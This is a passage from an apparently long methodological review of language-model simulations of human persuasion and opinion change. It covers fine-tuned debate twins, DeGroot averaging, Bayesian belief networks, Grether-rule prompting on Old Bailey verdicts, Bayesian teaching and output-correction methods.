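To explain the over-convergence, Chuang and colleagues compared each person's change in opinion with the gap between their stance and their first partner's. People tended to move towards their partner, and Llama's twins did so more strongly. This suggests that the twins yield too easily to whoever they are talking to. But a twin that gave a random final answer would also seem to move towards its partner, as in Proma and colleagues' measure of social influence. Random answers couldn't explain the over-convergence itself, because they would keep a group's opinions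 spread out.

Sycophancy is an obvious possible explanation for the twins' convergence, but they could also converge because they accept arguments more readily than they reject them. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) describes an earlier study that simulated debates, found this asymmetry, and attributed convergence to it rather than to sycophancy. Having the twins read the same arguments without a partner to please would help distinguish the two explanations.

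Bin Tareaf also shows that the spread of opinions isn't enough to describe how divided a group is. He ran 991 simulations of societies of 100 agents, who could choose whom to follow on a social network. Societies whose members had more varied personalities held a wider range of opinions but were less separated into camps. Societies whose members had similar personalities formed echo chambers in which nearly everyone agreed. A simulation could therefore match the spread of opinion among real people and still be wrong about who talks to whom. DEBATE can't test for this, because everyone in a group meets everyone else. Bin Tareaf's simulations have no matching human groups, so they can't show whether real societies behave this way.

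### What fine-tuning repaired

The twins might agree too much because nobody had trained the underlying models to talk like ordinary people in a discussion. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the human conversations. Each training example paired what a participant knew at a given moment with the message they wrote next, and training raised the probability the model assigned to that message. They used about 17,000 examples for Llama.

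They tested the fine-tuned models on new groups discussing topics the models had seen in training. In a separate run, they trained on 75 topics and tested on the other 32. The table shows the average ΔSD in full simulation before and after fine-tuning.

| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups, public | −0.08 | −0.18 → −0.11 | −0.33 → −0.14 | −0.35 → −0.12 |
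| New groups, private | −0.10 | −0.34 → −0.06 | −0.58 → −0.08 | −0.48 → −0.22 |
| New topics, public | −0.11 | −0.10 → −0.08 | −0.46 → −0.26 | −0.56 → −0.25 |
| New topics, private | −0.08 | −0.47 → −0.12 | −0.67 → −0.30 | −0.62 → −0.20 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the excess agreement on familiar topics. It helped less on new topics, where the private opinions of Qwen's and Mistral's twins still converged 2.5 to 4 times as much as people's. Even before fine-tuning, however, Llama's public posts on new topics converged only about as much as people's.

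In full simulation, 35 of the 36 errors across the three models, both tests and both kinds of opinion fell after fine-tuning. The exception was Mistral's convergence error for public posts on new topics, which rose from 0.79 to 0.81. The size of the improvement varied a lot. For private opinions in new groups, Llama's update error fell from 1.73 to 0.90 points, whereas Mistral's fell only from 1.26 to 1.18.

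The models still predicted particular groups poorly. Fine-tuned Llama's private opinions converged by 0.06 points on average, close to the human average of 0.10, but its prediction for a typical group was off by 0.56 points. A researcher could therefore use it to estimate whether short discussions generally bring Americans closer together, but not to predict whether four particular people will end up agreeing.

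These results all come from conversations lasting less than half an hour in total, with no follow-up a week later and no news in between that might have changed participants' opinions. Even after fine-tuning, errors were larger in full simulation than with real history, so drift may still be a problem.

### A one-number rival

Chuang and colleagues also compared the twins with DeGroot averaging, using the weights that best predicted individual stances in the training data. For new groups, the weight on a person's own stance in each round was 0.857 for public stances and 0.924 for private ones. Their version simplifies the process by having everyone average with their first partner in every round, even though people met someone new each time.

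Public stances converged even more under this rule than with Llama. Their spread fell by 0.37 points, compared with 0.18 for Llama and 0.08 for people. The rule still did well on convergence error in full simulation. This is possible because the error is calculated for each group and then averaged. Suppose the spread in three groups really changes by −0.5, 0 and +0.3. A rule that predicts −0.4 each time has an average error of 0.4. An erratic simulation that produces +0.4, −0.8 and +0.1 gets the average change almost right, but its average error is 0.63.

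The way the researchers fitted the rule may also explain why its predictions converge too much. People who answer 1 or 6, the ends of the scale, can only repeat their answer or move toward the middle when asked again. The best guess for an individual's next answer is therefore usually nearer the middle than their last one, even if nobody has persuaded them of anything. A group of these best guesses will be less spread out than the real group. To get a realistic spread, a simulation has to add random variation, as Milano and Marocco did for personality tests, but this makes its predictions for individuals worse.

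The fitted weights also show how little private opinions moved. After three rounds, a person's initial private opinion still has a weight of 0.924³, or 0.79, so the best rule of this kind is close to predicting no change. The no-change baseline is therefore an important comparison, but the main results instead use people's real answers with random noise added as the reference point. Fine-tuned Llama's private update error of 0.90 beats the no-change baseline only if people moved by more than 0.90 points on average. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, people who debated a chatbot moved by 0.87 points on a five-point scale, so the fine-tuned twins might do no better than a prediction that nobody's opinion changes.

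## Do explicit models of belief improve the simulation?

In the DEBATE simulations, a twin's opinion existed only in the text of the conversation, and the model had to infer it again for every message. Some researchers instead store the simulated person's beliefs as numbers in a separate program, which revises them with a fixed update rule. The language model only reads the arguments and writes the replies. A flattering message can then change those beliefs only through the rule, and researchers can inspect each step. But the researchers have to choose the beliefs, the links between them and the rule, and real people may not fit any of these choices.

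### A network of beliefs

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) presents such a simulator, built around a Bayesian network. The network is a set of statements, each with a probability of being true, and arrows that show which statements affect the probability of others. One statement is the claim under debate, such as "Social media are making people stupid." The rest are supporting beliefs, for example that short videos reduce people's attention span. The paper includes networks for 27 claims, with an average of 3.45 supporting beliefs each.

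The researchers built the networks from language model outputs, not surveys of real people. Gemini 3 Flash proposed four supporting beliefs for each claim and the links between them. A version of Llama 3.1 8B then estimated how likely a random American would be to give each combination of true and false answers, and the researchers calculated each network's probabilities from these estimates.

Each simulated person starts with a chosen degree of belief in the claim and responds to one kind of appeal (logic, emotion or authority). When the persuader sends a message, the simulator takes three steps:

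1. A language model splits the message into at most five argument units. It decides which beliefs or links each unit is about, how relevant it is to them, whether it helps the persuader, and how much it appeals to logic, emotion and authority.
2. A program updates the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model reads the new probabilities and writes the person's reply.

### One argument, step by step

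For each argument unit and each belief it concerns, the program calculates a force

f = φ·r/3

where r is the relevance, from 0 to 1, and φ is the strength of the rhetoric for this particular listener. It also calculates a direction

u = 2(p − 0.5)

where p runs from 0 for an argument that works fully against the persuader's goal to 1 for one that fully supports it. A supportive argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1 + f·u, and an opposing one has a ratio of 1/(1 + f·|u|).

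Suppose a simulated woman called Hana has three beliefs: social media are making people stupid, short videos reduce attention span, and social media help people learn. She gives the last two a probability of 0.5 each, and the two are independent. The table shows how probable she finds the first belief for each combination of the other two being true or false.

| | Videos reduce attention | Videos don't reduce attention |
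|---|---|---|
| Social media help people learn | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Social media don't help people learn | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The claim therefore has an average probability of 0.66 if videos reduce attention and 0.34 if they don't. Both figures come from a sample prompt that Moore and colleagues published. Hana starts at 0.50.

The persuader, who wants her to accept the claim, writes that in several studies heavy viewers of short videos lost focus sooner. The language model marks this as fully relevant to the belief about videos (r = 1) and fully supportive (p = 1). Hana responds to logic, so let φ be 0.9. Then f is 0.3, u is 1 and the likelihood ratio is 1.3. Her odds on the belief about videos rise from 1 to 1.3, so its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.565. Her belief about learning stays the same. The new probability of the claim is

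0.565 × 0.66 + 0.435 × 0.34 = 0.52

The argument moves Hana's belief in the claim by two percentage points. If it had addressed the claim directly with the same force, her belief would have moved to 0.565. If she responded only to emotion, φ might be 0.1, and her belief would stay at about 0.50.

The arithmetic is Bayesian, but the likelihood ratio comes from a language model's scores for relevance and rhetoric, not from an estimate of how probable the studies would be if the belief were true or false. As written, the rule also treats a repeated argument as new evidence. If the persuader made the same point in four messages, Hana would reach 0.58.

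The network's probabilities could mislead too, because they describe differences between people. People who think videos harm attention may be more likely to agree that social media make people stupid, but persuading someone of the first doesn't necessarily persuade them of the second. If both beliefs come from a general distrust of technology, changing Hana's mind about videos would not change her view of the claim.

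### Comparing the network with people

Moore and colleagues also collected data from people who chatted with GPT-5, which argued against their initial view. Participants rated the claim from 0 to 100 before the chat, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. In one group, 84 people discussed the claim about social media. Of these, 44 moved an average of only 4 points towards GPT-5's position, while the other 40 moved an average of 44 points. Those 40 moved early and then partly drifted back.

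The simulator's rule can't easily reproduce this drift. As long as the persuader's arguments support their goal, each one moves the belief further in the same direction. Friedkin and Johnsen's model includes a pull towards the initial opinion, which the rule lacks.

The researchers compared the network with two simulators that had no separate update step. One was an ordinary language model playing the person, and the other was a language model with a description of the network in its prompt.

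| Test | Network | Ordinary model | Model shown the network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, 0 to 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Gap between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | – |
| Extra movement after bare assertions | −0.069 | 0.076 | 0.098 | – |
| Error in replaying real people | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |

GPT-5.4 assigned the human-likeness scores after reading each conversation and the accompanying ratings. The scores measure whether a simulated person seems plausible to another language model, which is a weaker standard than predicting what a real person thought.

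The next test measures the gap between how far a simulated person moves when the persuader argues for a claim and how far they move when it argues against it, from mirror-image starting points. A smaller gap suggests that the simulated person responds more evenly to both sides, but one who never moved would also get a perfect score of 0. The test also has no human figure for comparison, and real people may well be easier to move in one direction.

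In the bare-assertion test, the persuader only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. Both simulators without the network moved more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, the repeated assertion moved the ordinary model's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03. The network resists such messages partly by design, since its rule multiplies everything by the strength of the rhetoric. Participants never saw the bare assertions, so we don't know how much the assertions would have changed their beliefs.

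This difference would matter to anyone who uses simulated people to choose a message. When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, the one that only repeated the claim came second against the ordinary model, first against the model shown the network, and last against the network itself.

Only the last row of the table tests whether the simulators predict how particular people change. The 84 people who discussed social media had rated the supporting beliefs as well as the claim, so each simulation could start from a real person's beliefs. The reported error is the average error in the final belief in the claim, the final supporting beliefs, and the changes in the supporting beliefs. The network's error was the lowest, but only 0.0025 below the ordinary model's, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result.

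The human figure in that row compares people who started with similar beliefs. Beating it may be easier than it sounds, because a prediction near the average is usually closer to a given person than another individual is. A baseline that predicts no change would be more informative. Its error on the claim would average at least 23 points, because the group moved an average of 23 points towards GPT-5's position. We don't know how it would do on the supporting beliefs, so we can't tell whether any of the simulators beats it overall.

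Describing the network in the prompt brought almost none of the benefits of updating it in a separate program. The improvement on the other tests therefore seems to come from doing the calculation outside the language model, rather than from telling the model which beliefs are related.

### Following an update rule on request

A simpler approach would be to tell the language model which rule to use and let it update the belief itself. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tried this with trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model plays the court, receives the evidence in three rounds, and decides after each round whether to convict.

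Some prompts told the model to follow Bayes' rule. Others used a rule from the economist David Grether, which raises each part of Bayes' rule to a power:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

With β above 1, the court overreacts to evidence, and with α below 1, it gives too little weight to its prior. Under a conservative rule, the court's belief moves only part of the way from the prior to the Bayesian answer. The study's "motivated" rule is similar, but how far the belief moves depends on the evidence. The court is motivated to stay near its initial belief, rather than to reach a verdict it would like. A fifth rule, explanation-based updating, gives evidence more weight when the pieces fit together into a causal story.

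Suppose the court puts the probability that a defendant is guilty at 0.2, then hears evidence that is four times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. A Bayesian court moves to 0.50. A court that follows Grether's rule with β = 2 moves to 0.80, and a conservative court that moves only halfway to the Bayesian answer ends at 0.35.

Large models followed the instructions fairly well. When the strongest evidence came first, GPT-5 convicted after the first round in 87% of trials under Bayes' rule, 77% under the motivated rule and 26% under the conservative rule. The rules made less difference to Llama 3.1 8B, which convicted in 47%, 51% and 41% of trials.

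Cheng and colleagues then trained three small models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the distance between the model's stated belief and the one the rule requires. For rule settings outside the training range, the average error fell from 0.237 to 0.175 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.266 to 0.170 in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.280 to 0.232 in Mistral 7B. The error rose in one combination, Mistral 7B on the motivated rule, from 0.159 to 0.241.

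These experiments show that models can follow a rule, because the correct answer in each case is the one the equation gives. A model could score perfectly even if no juror has ever followed that rule.

Cheng and colleagues did test models against human decisions. They estimated α, β and a threshold for conviction for each of 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases. For ten of the sessions, they gave these estimates to seven models and compared the models' verdicts with the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80.2% of verdicts with the estimates, compared with 71.1% when its prompt described the same tendencies in words. Five of the seven models did better with the equations, while two versions of Llama did slightly worse.

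However, the researchers had estimated the numbers from verdicts in the same sessions, so the threshold alone gives a model some information about how often that court convicted. Estimating the numbers from half of a session's cases and predicting the other half would be a fairer test. The study also treats the numbers as describing a judge, although juries gave the verdicts at the Old Bailey and different juries could sit in one session. Nobody recorded what the jurors believed before or during a trial, so the test covers only final decisions, not changes of belief.

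### Starting from a related belief

Better information about what someone believes might help even without an explicit update rule. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) took this approach a year before DEBATE, using a survey in which 564 Americans had rated 64 statements on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". A factor analysis had sorted the statements into nine groups, including one about the supernatural and another about partisan issues such as gun control. Ratings of statements within each group tended to rise and fall together.

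For each group of statements, the researchers picked the one most closely tied to the group and told a model how a particular person had rated it. The model then predicted that person's ratings of the other statements in the group. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE) for two of the models.

| What the model received | ChatGPT: supernatural | ChatGPT: partisan | ChatGPT: all groups | GPT-4o mini: all groups |
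|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 2.58 | 1.41 | 1.70 | 1.33 |
| Also a belief from another group | 2.26 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| Also a belief from the same group | 1.26 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.16 |

Giving the models a single related belief improved their predictions much more than demographics did, and an unrelated belief hardly helped. Telling ChatGPT whether someone thinks people can talk to the dead halved its error on other supernatural claims. Most of the improvement remained when the prompt also stated the same belief in a reversed form, so the models weren't just copying the rating they had been given.

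On partisan issues, the error fell by only 0.07 points for ChatGPT and 0.04 for GPT-4o mini, which limits the method's use in simulating political persuasion. HugAgent similarly found that GPT-4o could infer little about a person's view of one policy from an interview about another.

Chuang and colleagues tested only fixed answers, not changes in belief. They cite human studies in which a change in one attitude spread to related ones, and a belief network could in principle predict that spread. A direct test would be to persuade people about one statement, give the simulated people the same argument, and check whether the same other beliefs change in both groups.

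### Learning from a Bayesian

Another option is to train a language model to update its beliefs well by itself. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds. After each round, the model sees which flight the user wanted, and it has to infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

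A Bayesian program did the same task by keeping a probability for each of the 624 possible sets of preferences. Its recommendations were right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% both times, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

Qiu and colleagues then trained one copy of Gemma to imitate the Bayesian program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another to give the correct answers. After five rounds, the first copy scored 76% and the second 61%. The difference is probably because the program's guesses depend only on the evidence available so far. In early rounds, the correct answer depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet, so a model can't learn to infer it from that evidence.

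The training also improved performance on other tasks. Without further training, the copy of Gemma that had imitated the program scored 66% on hotel recommendations, up from 37% for the original, and 73% on web shopping, up from 54%.

This work does test change, because the model must revise its beliefs about a user after each choice. But Qiu and colleagues aimed for accuracy and state that they weren't trying to replicate human behaviour. When people made the recommendations, their accuracy rose only from 39% to 47%. A simulated person with the trained model's ability would learn far too much from each choice, which would add to the hyper-rationality that Peng and colleagues found in digital twins.

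Qiu and colleagues also tried dividing the work, much as Moore and colleagues do. They asked the model to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and had a separate program work out the recommendation. This generally did better than asking the model for a recommendation directly.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar beliefs inside the trained models. Using probes, the researchers could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both copies of Gemma. They then altered the activations to implant a different preference and checked whether the recommendation changed or stayed the same as it should. The copy trained on the Bayesian program's guesses got this right 77% of the time, while the copy trained on correct answers got 52%, close to the 50% expected by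 chance.

When a separate program calculated recommendations from the beliefs the probes had found, agreement with the Bayesian program rose from 84% to 86% for the first copy and from 69% to 78% for the second. Training on a Bayesian's guesses therefore gave the model better beliefs and taught it to use them. The remaining errors seem to come mostly from errors in the beliefs.

### Learning from human choices

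A simulation of ordinary people could learn from their behaviour, including their mistakes. Marcel Binz and colleagues took this approach in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing psychological models did.

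Many of these experiments involve learning, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Centaur's tests therefore cover one kind of updating, in which people make choices and learn from the rewards. The participants don't respond to arguments or state opinions.

Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to always answer "J", and Centaur still often gave the answers people had given to the original task. It may have learned to rely more on statistical patterns in the answers than on the text of the task. That would be a serious weakness in a simulation of persuasion, where the effect depends on what the text says.

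Fine-tuning on DEBATE's conversations is closer to what such a simulation needs. It brought the level of agreement in simulated groups nearer to that in human groups, but predictions for particular groups stayed poor.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Researchers can also correct the language model's output without changing the model. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) adapts synthetic control, a method economists use to estimate what would have happened in a region without a new policy by combining data from other regions. In a simple version, a researcher finds a combination of answers to old questions that reproduces the twins' answers to a new one, then applies the same combination to a real person's answers. If the average of questions 1 and 2 works well for the twins, and a person answered 2 and 4 to those questions, the corrected prediction is 3.

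The study compares ten correction methods, using 13 types of persona, three language models and two datasets. The best method improved the correlation with individuals' answers by up to 50%, and corrections reduced the difference between simulated and real distributions by 50% to 90%. These are relative gains, so a correlation of 0.2, like the one Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, would rise to at most 0.3.

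The reported gains are for fixed answers, including answers to new questions and from new groups of people. To apply the correction to persuasion, researchers could treat someone's opinion after an argument as the answer to a new question. But the method would then assume that the twins' opinions before and after the argument are related in the same way as people's. If the twins change their opinions in response to bare assertions and people don't, the correction could carry that error into its predictions.
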